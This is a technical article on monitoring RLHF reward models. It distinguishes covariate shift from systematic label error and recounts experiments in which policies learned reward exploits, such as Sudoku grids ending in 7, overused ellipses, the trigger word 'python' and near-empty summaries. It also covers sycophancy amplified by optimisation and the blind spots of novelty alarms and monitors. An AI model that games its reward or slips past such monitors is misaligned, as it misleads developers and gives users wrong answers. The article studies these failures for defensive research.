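# Covariate Shift and Systematic Label Error in Reward Model Monitoring

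## How a reward model is trained, used and monitored

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. It learns to predict human judgements from people's comparisons of a sample of responses. Chatbot developers use its scores in place of human judgement to train a language model, because people cannot rate every answer the language model writes during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *policy* is the language model that developers train to score highly, or whose outputs they select for high scores.

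The scores can mislead the policy for two reasons. The reward model may have to score prompts or responses unlike those it was trained on, or the people who supplied the comparisons may have made systematic errors. The resulting behaviour can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar data seems suited only to the first problem.

### From comparisons to a score

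Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. One response reads "It opened in 1899." Another reads "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1889." The second is right. A rater marks the one they think is better, and that mark is the label. The label is meant to record the *target preference*, the judgement the developer wants, which here favours the accurate answer. A rater who tends to favour confident answers will sometimes mark the first one instead.

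The raters that supply labels can be human annotators, a prompted language model, or both, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes.

The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ above zero, and it beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form that reward models use. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

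P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that because only score differences matter, adding any constant to the scores of all the responses to one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, which matters later for one of the alarms.

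A small bias among raters carries over into the scores fitted with this formula. If a confident answer and a hedged one have equal merit, raters should pick each half the time. If they instead pick the confident one 53% of the time, its fitted score will be about 0.12 higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives these figures as an illustration and does not measure them in any real dataset.

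### From a score to a policy

Developers then put pressure on the score, in one of two ways. The first is training. The policy π learns to raise its average score while paying a penalty for moving away from the model π₀ it started as:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting distribution, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y) / λ) and rescales. A small difference in reward therefore has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker. A lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the confident answer against the hedged one by exp(0.12 / λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1 and about 11 when λ is 0.05.

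The second way, best-of-n selection, needs no training. The starting model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting KL divergence from the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the size of a score difference hardly matters if nothing else separates the candidates. If half of the starting model's responses are confident, and the reward model favors that tone but scores the responses equally otherwise, best-of-4 returns a confident response 94% of the time.

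Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version, that either kind of pressure makes a trait more common when the trait goes together with a suitably weighted measure of high reward among the starting model's responses. The trait they study is agreement with a user's false belief. They sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, scored them with public reward models, and found that agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. They argue that optimisation amplifies a bias already present in the reward rather than creating it. A pattern like this, which earns more reward than the target preference justifies, is a *reward exploit*.

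### Three factors in the training data

Every labelled comparison comes about in the same order. Someone chooses a prompt, a language model writes two responses to it, and a rater labels the pair. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of the result as a product, which groups into three factors:

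P(x) × [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)] × P(label | x, y₁, y₂).

The first factor is the distribution of prompts. The second, in brackets, is the distribution of responses given a prompt, and the last is the rule that assigns labels given a prompt and a response. The rule is probabilistic because raters do not all agree.

*Covariate shift* is a change in either of the first two factors while the label rule stays the same. This is the standard assumption in statistics, where *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) states it as a fixed distribution of the outcome given the inputs, with only the inputs free to move. In RLHF the prompts may move because users ask about things that the labelled set did not cover. The responses are bound to move, since moving them is the purpose of training the policy. (Whether both have to stay put for a reward model to remain reliable is a separate question.)

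*Systematic label error* occurs in the third factor. The labels differ from the target preference in a consistent direction, so more data does not average the error out.

The Eiffel Tower example can go wrong through covariate shift or systematic label error. In the first case, the raters check facts and always mark the accurate answer, but the accurate answers in the labelled set also happen to be the confident ones, so a reward model could fit the labels well by scoring tone. Its scores become wrong once the policy starts to write confident falsehoods, which were rare in the labelled set. The same raters would judge these new answers correctly, so asking them for more labels would fix the problem. In the second case, the labelled set contains plenty of confident falsehoods and the raters prefer them. The reward model fits that preference accurately, and new labels from the same raters would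 only confirm it. The user gets confident, wrong answers in both cases.

Covariate shift does harm because a reward model is an approximation that fits best where its training data are plentiful. Ackermann and colleagues use this to explain overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people find the responses no better, or worse. They propose retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight is a ratio of two products like the one above, and the label rule cancels because it appears in both. The correction therefore has the advantage of needing no new labels, but it also cannot fix a mistaken label rule. Their analysis defines human preference as the goal, so systematic label error cannot arise in it.

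A bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, keeps the two problems apart. They compare the value of a policy under the learned reward with its value under the target reward, and show that the gap is at most

C × √L.

L is the reward model's mean squared error against the target reward on the distribution it was trained on. C measures how far the prompts and the policy's responses have moved from that distribution, and equals 1 when they haven't moved. Under covariate shift, L is small and C is large. Under systematic label error, the bound allows a large gap even when C is exactly 1, because L is large. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a policy has gone wrong. But it shows why a mistaken label rule can cause harm even when nothing changes between training and use.

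### Noise, consistent error and changing preferences

Raters also make mistakes in no particular direction, and this *random label noise* is a much milder problem. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, an answer that should win with probability 0.8 wins with probability 0.68 when ε is 0.2. The better answer still wins more often, though by a smaller margin, and enough data will show it. If the flip rate is known, the shrinkage can also be corrected. For a related training method, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss and breaks down only as ε reaches one half.

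Reward models tolerate a good deal of random label error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly random labels and tested them on RewardBench, which measures whether reward models pick the better response. The average score was 0.804 with 25% of the labels corrupted, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when the labels were entirely random.

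Collecting more labels does not average out consistent error. In the earlier example, raters choose the confident one of two equally good answers 53% of the time. The standard error of that observed share is 5 percentage points with 100 labels, which is too large to reveal the 3-point tilt, but only half a point with 10,000 labels, so the reward model can learn the tilt quite precisely. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a synthetic experiment with the same structure. One source of labels follows the true scoring rule with random noise added to each comparison, while a biased teacher follows a rule displaced in a fixed direction, with no added noise, so more labels from that teacher can only give a more precise estimate of the displaced rule.

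Adding raters does not help either if they share the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average bias but makes it harder to measure.

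Real labels do not fall neatly into the two kinds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts, so even noise without a direction is spread unevenly across prompts.

Some evidence suggests that raters favour confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer the same kinds of request in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of the answers themselves as a check. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though the researchers could not tell which caused which, and their own annotations are a useful but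 not an impartial standard. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that all five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge in front. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. They did not trace this back to labels, so the link between the two findings is plausible but unproven. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters also favour length and agreement with the user.

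The target preference may change after the labels are collected. If people come to want more hedging on medical questions, for example, labels that were right then would be wrong now. Statisticians call a change in the rule from inputs to labels *concept shift*, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures it by comparing the label distributions of two domains at the same input. That comparison would not detect a preference for confidence that raters held equally last year and today. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk question whether raters express one stable preference at all, since stress or fatigue may alter what they reward. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it.

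### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

The routine check on a reward model is to count how often it agrees with held-out labelled comparisons. Suppose 1,000 of these comparisons pair a confident falsehood with a hedged truth, and the raters chose the falsehood in 600. A reward model that always favours confidence scores 60% on them, while one that always favours the truth scores 40%. The check measures agreement with the raters, so when the held-out labels share the error of the training labels, it gives the worse model the higher score. Measuring L, the error against the target reward, would expose the problem, but Tang and colleagues remark that it typically cannot be observed directly from pairwise labels.

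High accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will remain accurate under covariate shift. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged when the distribution of responses shifted.

### Alarms that need no new labels

Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect, so monitors often do without them. A *novelty alarm* flags unfamiliar prompts or responses by comparing them with a *reference distribution*, usually the reward model's training data. Four basic kinds are common.

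A density alarm fits a probability model to the reference texts, or to numerical representations of them, and flags texts to which that model assigns low probability. A distance alarm measures how far the reward model's internal representation of a new response is from those of the reference examples. An energy alarm uses only the reward model's output scores and treats high scores as a sign of familiarity. A disagreement alarm compares several reward models' scores for the same response and flags the response if they differ.

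The choice often depends on access. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score to reward models because distance methods need internal representations, and because developers do not always release the training data. For a prompt and two responses their score is

S = −log(exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)),

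with higher values meaning less familiar. Two weaknesses follow from the formula, though neither is a finding of theirs. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no comparison, yet it moves S by the same amount, so part of the reading depends on an offset that the basic training loss leaves open. And if the reward model has learned to overrate confident answers, their high scores push S down, and the confident falsehood about the Eiffel Tower registers as more familiar than the hedged truth.

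A monitor can use a *per-response alarm*, which judges each response separately, or a *population-level alarm*, which compares how often features occur across many responses with how often they occur in the reference distribution. A per-response alarm is unlikely to flag a confident sentence about a monument when half the reference set is similarly confident. In the best-of-4 example, a population-level alarm could detect that confident answers had risen from 50% to 94%. It could not distinguish a better-informed policy from one that had found a reward exploit, because that depends on whether the labels were right, which unlabelled data provably cannot establish without further assumptions.

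## A Sudoku experiment that plants each kind of error separately

It is usually hard to tell why a reward model gave a bad response a high score, because there is no independent check on what the score should have been. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using Sudoku, where a short program can check any answer. Their study was an early one to separate annotation errors, naturally occurring spurious correlations and covariate shift as causes of reward exploits. By a spurious correlation, they mean that the labels are correct but the choice of examples makes some superficial feature predict them. They planted each cause in a separate set of labelled grids, then trained a reward model and a policy on each set.

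A valid Sudoku fills a 9×9 grid with the digits 1 to 9 so that no digit repeats in any row, column or 3×3 box. Pang and colleagues wrote each grid out as 81 digits, row by row. The prompt gives the first 36 to 80 digits and the policy writes the rest. The target preference is that the finished grid is valid. The reward model learns from single grids marked valid or invalid, not from comparisons, and its score is the probability it assigns to "valid". The policy first learns to imitate valid grids and then trains against the reward model with a KL penalty. Because the researchers wanted to show exploits, they chose the penalty weight that gave the highest reward.

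They ran no novelty alarms, so one can only infer from their data what an alarm would have shown.

### 500 wrong labels in a million

For the annotation-error experiment, the labelled set held one million grids, half marked valid and half marked invalid. Of the grids marked valid, 500 were invalid. These were the only grids in the set that ended in 7, so every grid ending in 7 was mislabelled.

The reward model agreed with 99.3% of the held-out labels. It also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers sampled. It rejected another 1,000 that ended in 7 but were too short, so the final 7 seems to have mattered only in full grids. The held-out check could not have exposed this error, because about 25 of the 50,000 test grids would be mislabelled in the same way.

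Reinforcement learning then turned a rare mistake into the policy's normal behaviour. The average reward rose above 0.8, and the share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85%. With an accurate reward, that average would mean more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout training. A baseline that only imitated the 500,000 grids marked valid, mistakes included, succeeded 74.7% of the time. Imitation copies a pattern roughly as often as it occurs, and only 0.1% of those grids ended in 7. In reinforcement learning, only the KL penalty discourages the policy from making a rare pattern common.

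A per-response alarm might have caught these outputs, depending on what it measured. Only one labelled grid in 2,000 ended in 7, so a density alarm that gave weight to the last digit could have flagged every exploit. A density alarm that scored the whole string could easily have missed them, because the last digit is only one of 81. A distance alarm might even have rated the exploits as close to the reference data, because 500 reference grids also ended in 7 and the reward model apparently treated all such grids alike.

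A population-level alarm that counted final digits would almost certainly have fired, because the share of 7s rose from 0.05% to about 85%. Wrong labels caused this rise, which complicates the claim that alarms for unfamiliar data can catch only covariate shift. However, the alarm would have detected the change in endings, not the mistake in the labels. A perfect solver given ordinary puzzles would also have set it off, because by symmetry one ordinary Sudoku in nine ends in 7, over 200 times the share in the labelled set.

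The alarm also worked partly because the mislabelled pattern was rare. If half the labelled grids had ended in 7 and the raters had wrongly accepted the invalid ones, a rise to 85% would have been as hard to interpret as the rise in confident answers in the earlier best-of-4 example. The planted error was therefore unusually easy for a novelty alarm to detect, since it combined wrong labels with very few labelled examples.

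### Correct labels on a lopsided set of examples

For the spurious-correlation experiment, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labelled. The last nine digits, which form the bottom row, are all different in a valid grid. Nine random digits are all different only about once in a thousand tries, so 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit there.

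A reward model could therefore reach about 99.95% accuracy by checking only the bottom row. It would accept every valid grid and wrongly accept only about 200 invalid ones. The actual reward model scored 99.9% on the test split. The researchers then counted what the policy wrote during its first 1,500 training steps. The average reward is in parentheses.

| Last nine digits | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
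|---|---|---|
| All different | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |
| Some repeated | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |

Of the outputs without a repeat, 92.8% were wrong, and they earned almost as much as the valid ones.

The 0.670 in the bottom row of the table is odd. Every labelled grid with such a repeat was invalid, so a reward model that had learned only the bottom-row rule should have scored these outputs near zero. A likely reason is that the policy's outputs were a new kind of grid. The labelled invalid grids were random throughout, while each of the policy's grids began with at least 36 digits from a valid Sudoku. The labelled set contained hardly anything that was mostly right and partly wrong. (The set with the 500 wrong labels did: 300,000 of its invalid grids were valid ones with two cells swapped.)

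There is a good case for treating this experiment as a gap in coverage, because the rule that assigned labels always matched the target preference. The labelled set had only about 200 examples showing that an invalid grid can have a good bottom row, against 200,000 valid grids with good bottom rows. Labelling the policy's own outputs would have supplied as many more counterexamples as needed. In the annotation-error experiment, more labelling would not have helped, because the same raters would have kept approving grids that end in 7.

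There are two arguments for calling it a kind of its own. One is that the training method is partly responsible. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always determined the label. Another, larger in scale, agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The classifier fitted its training data perfectly but scored below 40% when the researchers reversed the second feature's relation to the label. It had relied on that feature as a shortcut and used irrelevant noise to memorise the exceptions. So even correct labels and a fair number of counterexamples may not prevent this kind of failure. However, the paper's theorem guarantees failure only when the exceptions are few relative to the number of features, so this is still a problem of coverage,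 though it may take more counterexamples to fix.

A developer cannot repair the Sudoku reward model by making it ignore repeats, because a bottom row without repeats is necessary for a correct solution, though not sufficient. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such features from those that are irrelevant to a label. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, while the word "not" can be essential to whether one sentence contradicts another, but does not settle the matter alone. They found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation hurt its performance significantly.

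This second distinction matters for repairs but not for monitoring. For monitoring, the experiment belongs with covariate shift, because correct labels on the new outputs would reveal the problem.

A novelty alarm could easily misread this form of covariate shift, however. If the reward model's internal representation mostly encoded the bottom row, a per-response alarm that relied on it would probably have placed the invalid outputs among the valid grids. A population-level alarm that counted bottom rows with no repeated digits would have recorded a rise from 50% of the labelled grids to 91% of the outputs. A perfect solver would have reached 100% and looked even more suspicious. The revealing change was the rise in grids with a good bottom row and a fault elsewhere, from about 0.05% to 84%. To count those grids, a monitor has to check whether each grid is valid, so it no longer works without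 labels.

Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in machine translation. They trained a reward model to predict whether each word was free of error, using Chinese-to-English translations in which professional annotators had marked the errors. The annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, which is reasonable because an ellipsis is seldom what makes a sentence wrong. The policy learned to put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the imitation model. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the labelled data. One output reads "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". A count of word frequencies would probably have caught both problems, but an alarm that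 judged one translation at a time would have had little basis for flagging an ellipsis.

In another run the phrase was "in accordance with", and the researchers suspected that suppressing one such token would only lead the policy to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* later produced an example with a modern chat model. A length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases in reward models to patterns in widely used preference data, so lopsided examples also occur outside translation.

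### Outputs that the labelled set never covered

In the covariate-shift experiment, all 400,000 labelled grids ended in 1. Half were valid, and the labels were correct. The reward model reached 96.5% accuracy on the test split. It accepted only 1 of 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 1, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit.

The reward model still rejected the other 341, but during reinforcement learning the reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid. A reward model can therefore cause trouble without being wrong everywhere outside its training data, as long as the policy finds the places where the model is wrong.

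This case suits a novelty alarm best. Any output ending in 2 to 9 lies outside the reference distribution, so either kind of alarm would have flagged it with certainty if it checked the last digit. It would also have flagged correct grids with those endings, but this matters less because the reward model's scores were unreliable for all of them. Pang and colleagues do not report how many of the policy's outputs ended in each digit, so it is an assumption that the policy failed mainly by producing outputs outside the reference distribution.

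Two less contrived language tasks show the same thing. In one, the policy had to summarise a cluster of news articles, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the summary was faithful to them. The shortest summary in the labelled data was 7 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most 2 tokens, and an alarm on length would have flagged each of these. A near-empty summary is arguably faithful, since it asserts almost nothing, but no one had labelled one as acceptable.

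The other task was German-to-English translation, with a reward called BLEURT that was trained on expert ratings. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. BLEURT did not penalize repetition on long inputs, where highly repetitive translations averaged 42.7 and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. The policy's long translations became more repetitive as training went on, even under large KL penalties. Its overall BLEURT score on the test set was 65.5, against 63.9 for the imitation model, so someone watching only the average would have seen an improvement. A per-response alarm that measured repetition could have picked out the bad translations, but averaging repetition over all inputs might have diluted the signal, because the bad translations were confined to unusually long inputs.

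### Small models and artificial errors

The Sudoku policies had 43,000 parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. The labels came from a rule rather than people, and the researchers arranged the 500 wrong ones so that no correct label contradicted them. The three labelled sets also differ in size and in how the invalid grids were made, so the results do not show which cause is worst. Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that reward exploits exist in text generation, not that they are inevitable, and that their work leaves open how easily such exploits arise in practice.

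In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems, using an answer-checking program in place of a reward model, and planted errors in the checker. With an accurate checker, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code it could not run and then giving arbitrary numbers. When the trigger word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Correct solutions can open with that word too, but once every output earns full reward, the reward no longer pushes the model towards correct answers. The same patterns appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

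Their results also suggest that some planted errors do no harm. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it never found the exploit. In other runs, phrases that were fairly rare at the start and appeared with wrong answers tended to die out before the policy could exploit them. The final 7 in the Sudoku experiment was rarer than any of these phrases and appeared almost entirely with invalid grids, yet it came to dominate the policy's outputs. This may be because it is a single digit, which a policy that samples many outputs soon produces by chance. The two set-ups differ in many other ways, and neither study tests this explanation.

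The trigger's reliability also mattered. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The Sudoku reward model accepted every sampled full grid with the telltale ending, which is the most favourable condition for an exploit.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of their cases, which had no planted error, stock opening phrases easily swayed a language model acting as judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The direction of the error also matters. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which studies models that produce their own rewards, the same total amount of error did much more damage when it came from rewarding wrong answers than from failing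 to reward right ones. This evidence all concerns rewards for correct answers, and reward models trained on human taste may behave differently.

### The proposed fixes

Pang and colleagues discuss two main groups of remedies, without testing most of them. One restricts the policy and the other repairs the reward.

The common way to restrict a policy is to keep it near the imitation model, usually with a stronger KL penalty. By a rough calculation, if the imitation model ends 0.1% of grids in 7, moving to 85% requires a KL divergence of at least 5.4. A penalty weight of 0.01 then subtracts only about 0.05 from the policy's reward. A weight of 0.1 subtracts about 0.54 on a scale that stops at 1, which is probably enough to make the exploit not worthwhile. But a pattern that starts at 50% can reach 85% with a divergence of only 0.27, and even the heavier weight then subtracts less than 0.03.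 Like a novelty alarm, a KL penalty therefore works against exploits that start out rare but does little against common ones.

The researchers also object that an imitation model trained on few examples may be poor, and that holding the policy close to it would rule out real improvements. They add that imitation models have faults such as repetition, and that the penalty is hard to tune. Choosing the penalty's weight by the reward defeats its purpose, so a developer needs a second measure of quality.

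Another restriction trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the policy's outputs from reference texts, and trains the policy to produce outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish from them. This is close to using a novelty alarm as a training signal. It would probably discourage two-token summaries, but it does not discourage the mistake the raters favour if the reference texts contain it. Pang and colleagues also mention methods that lower the estimated reward of unfamiliar outputs, and methods that learn from demonstrations without letting the policy explore.

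To repair the reward, the researchers favour collecting new labels on the policy's latest outputs, retraining the reward model, and repeating. This is the natural remedy for the spurious-correlation and covariate-shift experiments. It is expensive, especially where only professional translators can supply the labels, and the number of rounds needed can't be known in advance. It helps with systematic label error only if the new labels come from someone who does not share that error. The researchers recognise a version of this problem, and suggest that if the choice of raters unavoidably skews the labels, developers may need to write down principles for the model to follow instead.

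Egashira and colleagues tested how much better labels help by switching between the faulty checker and an accurate one. For the milder triggers, using the accurate checker on one training step in ten brought the models close to normal accuracy. The "python" trigger required it on every second step. In most cases, the models learned to write the trigger alongside correct working. A population-level alarm that counted the word "Certainly" would probably have kept firing even though the policy's answers were now right.

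## Why unlabelled data cannot reveal wrong labels

In the Sudoku experiment, counting the final digits would have exposed a pattern caused by wrong labels, but it would not have shown that the labels were wrong. No alarm computed from the recorded data could have shown that, regardless of how the alarm worked.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a company trains a travel assistant. Some of its responses give a direct recommendation ("Take the train"), while others lay out the options and let the user choose. When two responses are otherwise equally good, raters pick the direct one slightly more often.

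Now imagine two worlds in which all of this holds. They share the same prompts, responses and recorded labels, and therefore the same reward model and policy, and differ only in the target preference. In the accurate-labels world, direct recommendations serve users better. In the wrong-labels world, the options would serve users better, and the decisive tone has misled the raters.

Let D stand for everything the company has recorded, and let T be any alarm that it computes from D, with T(D) = 1 when the alarm fires. The target preference played no part in producing D. The raters' actual behaviour determined the labels, the labels determined the reward model, and the reward model determined what the policy learned to write. D therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and

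P(T(D) = 1 | labels wrong) = P(T(D) = 1 | labels accurate).

The left side is the alarm's detection rate and the right side is its false-alarm rate. An alarm that fires in 90% of cases with wrong labels also fires in 90% of the matching cases with accurate labels, so it does no better than an alarm that fires at random 90% of the time. The proof holds for any T, including a large neural network or a combination of all four basic kinds of alarm. T can also use the recorded labels, so held-out accuracy and agreement among the raters do not help either.

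*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes a narrower claim about automated risk decisions. If the rule connecting inputs to outcomes changes but the distribution of the inputs does not, the distribution of every input statistic also stays the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds that a changed rule can become detectable if the inputs change along with it. The systems in these papers have old labels that reliably record the old rule. A reward model can lack such a baseline if its raters have always favoured the direct answer.

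Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved an earlier and more general result. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from that R. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore R and always produce the observed behaviour. More observation would not help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

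Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of people's choices is often wrong, because one of the simplest is that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they choose. For preference labels, this means that raters have no biases, which is what standard reward model training assumes, apart from random noise. Another explanation reverses both what people want and how they act on it, and it is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is looser than the theorem, since an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language used to write it down.

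### What gets around the proof

More accurate new labels can show whether the original labels are wrong. Suppose an expert judges such pairs correctly 90% of the time, and reviews three comparisons in which the raters chose the direct recommendation. If the expert disagrees with all three choices, the odds that the labels are wrong rise by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. Asking the original raters again does not change the odds. The expert also has to review responses that the error affects. If it affects 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 contains about one of them. An alarm can help by suggesting which responses to send to the expert.

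The alternative is to assume something about the target preference. The jump in Sudoku grids ending in 7 looked suspicious only because the rules of Sudoku give no reason to favour a 7. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

An assumption can also come from experience. If a company has found that seven of the last ten sudden jumps in some feature were reward exploits, it has good reason to suspect the next one. But someone had to judge those ten cases, so the company is still relying on older labels.

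Research on monitoring other kinds of model has reached a similar conclusion. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) summarises proofs that no one can predict a model's degradation with certainty from unlabelled data, and notes that the task becomes feasible under specific assumptions, such as knowing what causes the data to change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers an algorithm that provably detects deterioration, also under assumptions about how the data change. Such guarantees are useful when the assumptions are plausible, but they concern how well a model predicts its labels, and connecting those labels to the target preference requires a further assumption.

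### A detected change may be harmless

The same limit applies to covariate shift. Suppose the travel assistant's raters are accurate, but every labelled prompt is in English and users begin to write in Welsh. The reward model's scores for Welsh responses may be right or wrong. The recorded data are the same either way, so an alarm for unfamiliar prompts fires equally often in both cases. Unlike with systematic label error, the original raters, or equally careful ones who read Welsh, could determine whether the scores are right.

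*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, explains that a distance between two distributions has no sign. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly on easy prompts and 75% on hard ones, and half the prompts are easy, so its accuracy is 85%. Accuracy rises to 91% if the share of easy prompts grows to 80%, and drops to 79% if the share falls to 20%. The total variation distance, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, is 0.3 in both cases, so it does not show whether accuracy rose or fell. The PFN paper's experiments on income and hospital readmission data include shifts that did no harm, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* criticises earlier shift detectors for raising false alarms on harmless shifts.

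A monitor could instead define harm by the model's error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's running error exceeds its level before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. This is the right quantity for covariate shift but, like held-out accuracy, it does not reveal the raters' bias if the labels used to measure the error share that bias.

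An alarm can also miss a large shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example for a standard type of monitor that scores how well each new observation fits the expected pattern. In a simple case, the data form a cloud of points around a sloping line, and the monitor scores each point by its vertical distance from the line. If the whole cloud slides along the line, the distances keep the same distribution, so the monitor raises no alarm however far the cloud moves. This is a pure covariate shift, because the relation between the two variables has not changed. A model that had learned the line perfectly would still be accurate, but one that had learned it only where the original points lay might go badly wrong without any warning.

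### What the detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that most methods for detecting unfamiliar data measure something that only tends to accompany unfamiliarity. They show cases in which one occurs without the other.

A distance alarm depends on what the model has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance alarm could detect pictures of dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537. This is the probability that the alarm rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, and its representations of them overlapped. A reward model whose training has not required it to tell sound recommendations from unsound ones could have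 the same problem.

Alarms based on a classifier's outputs do not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from inputs whose label is uncertain. A familiar image can be ambiguous, and a classifier can be highly confident about an image unlike any in its training data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 90% of the examples from two other language datasets passed as familiar. One of those datasets uses the same task with different texts, so missing that shift was not necessarily harmful.

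Disagreement among models has a related weakness. As the training data grow, the models that fit them become more alike and disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs are still possible.

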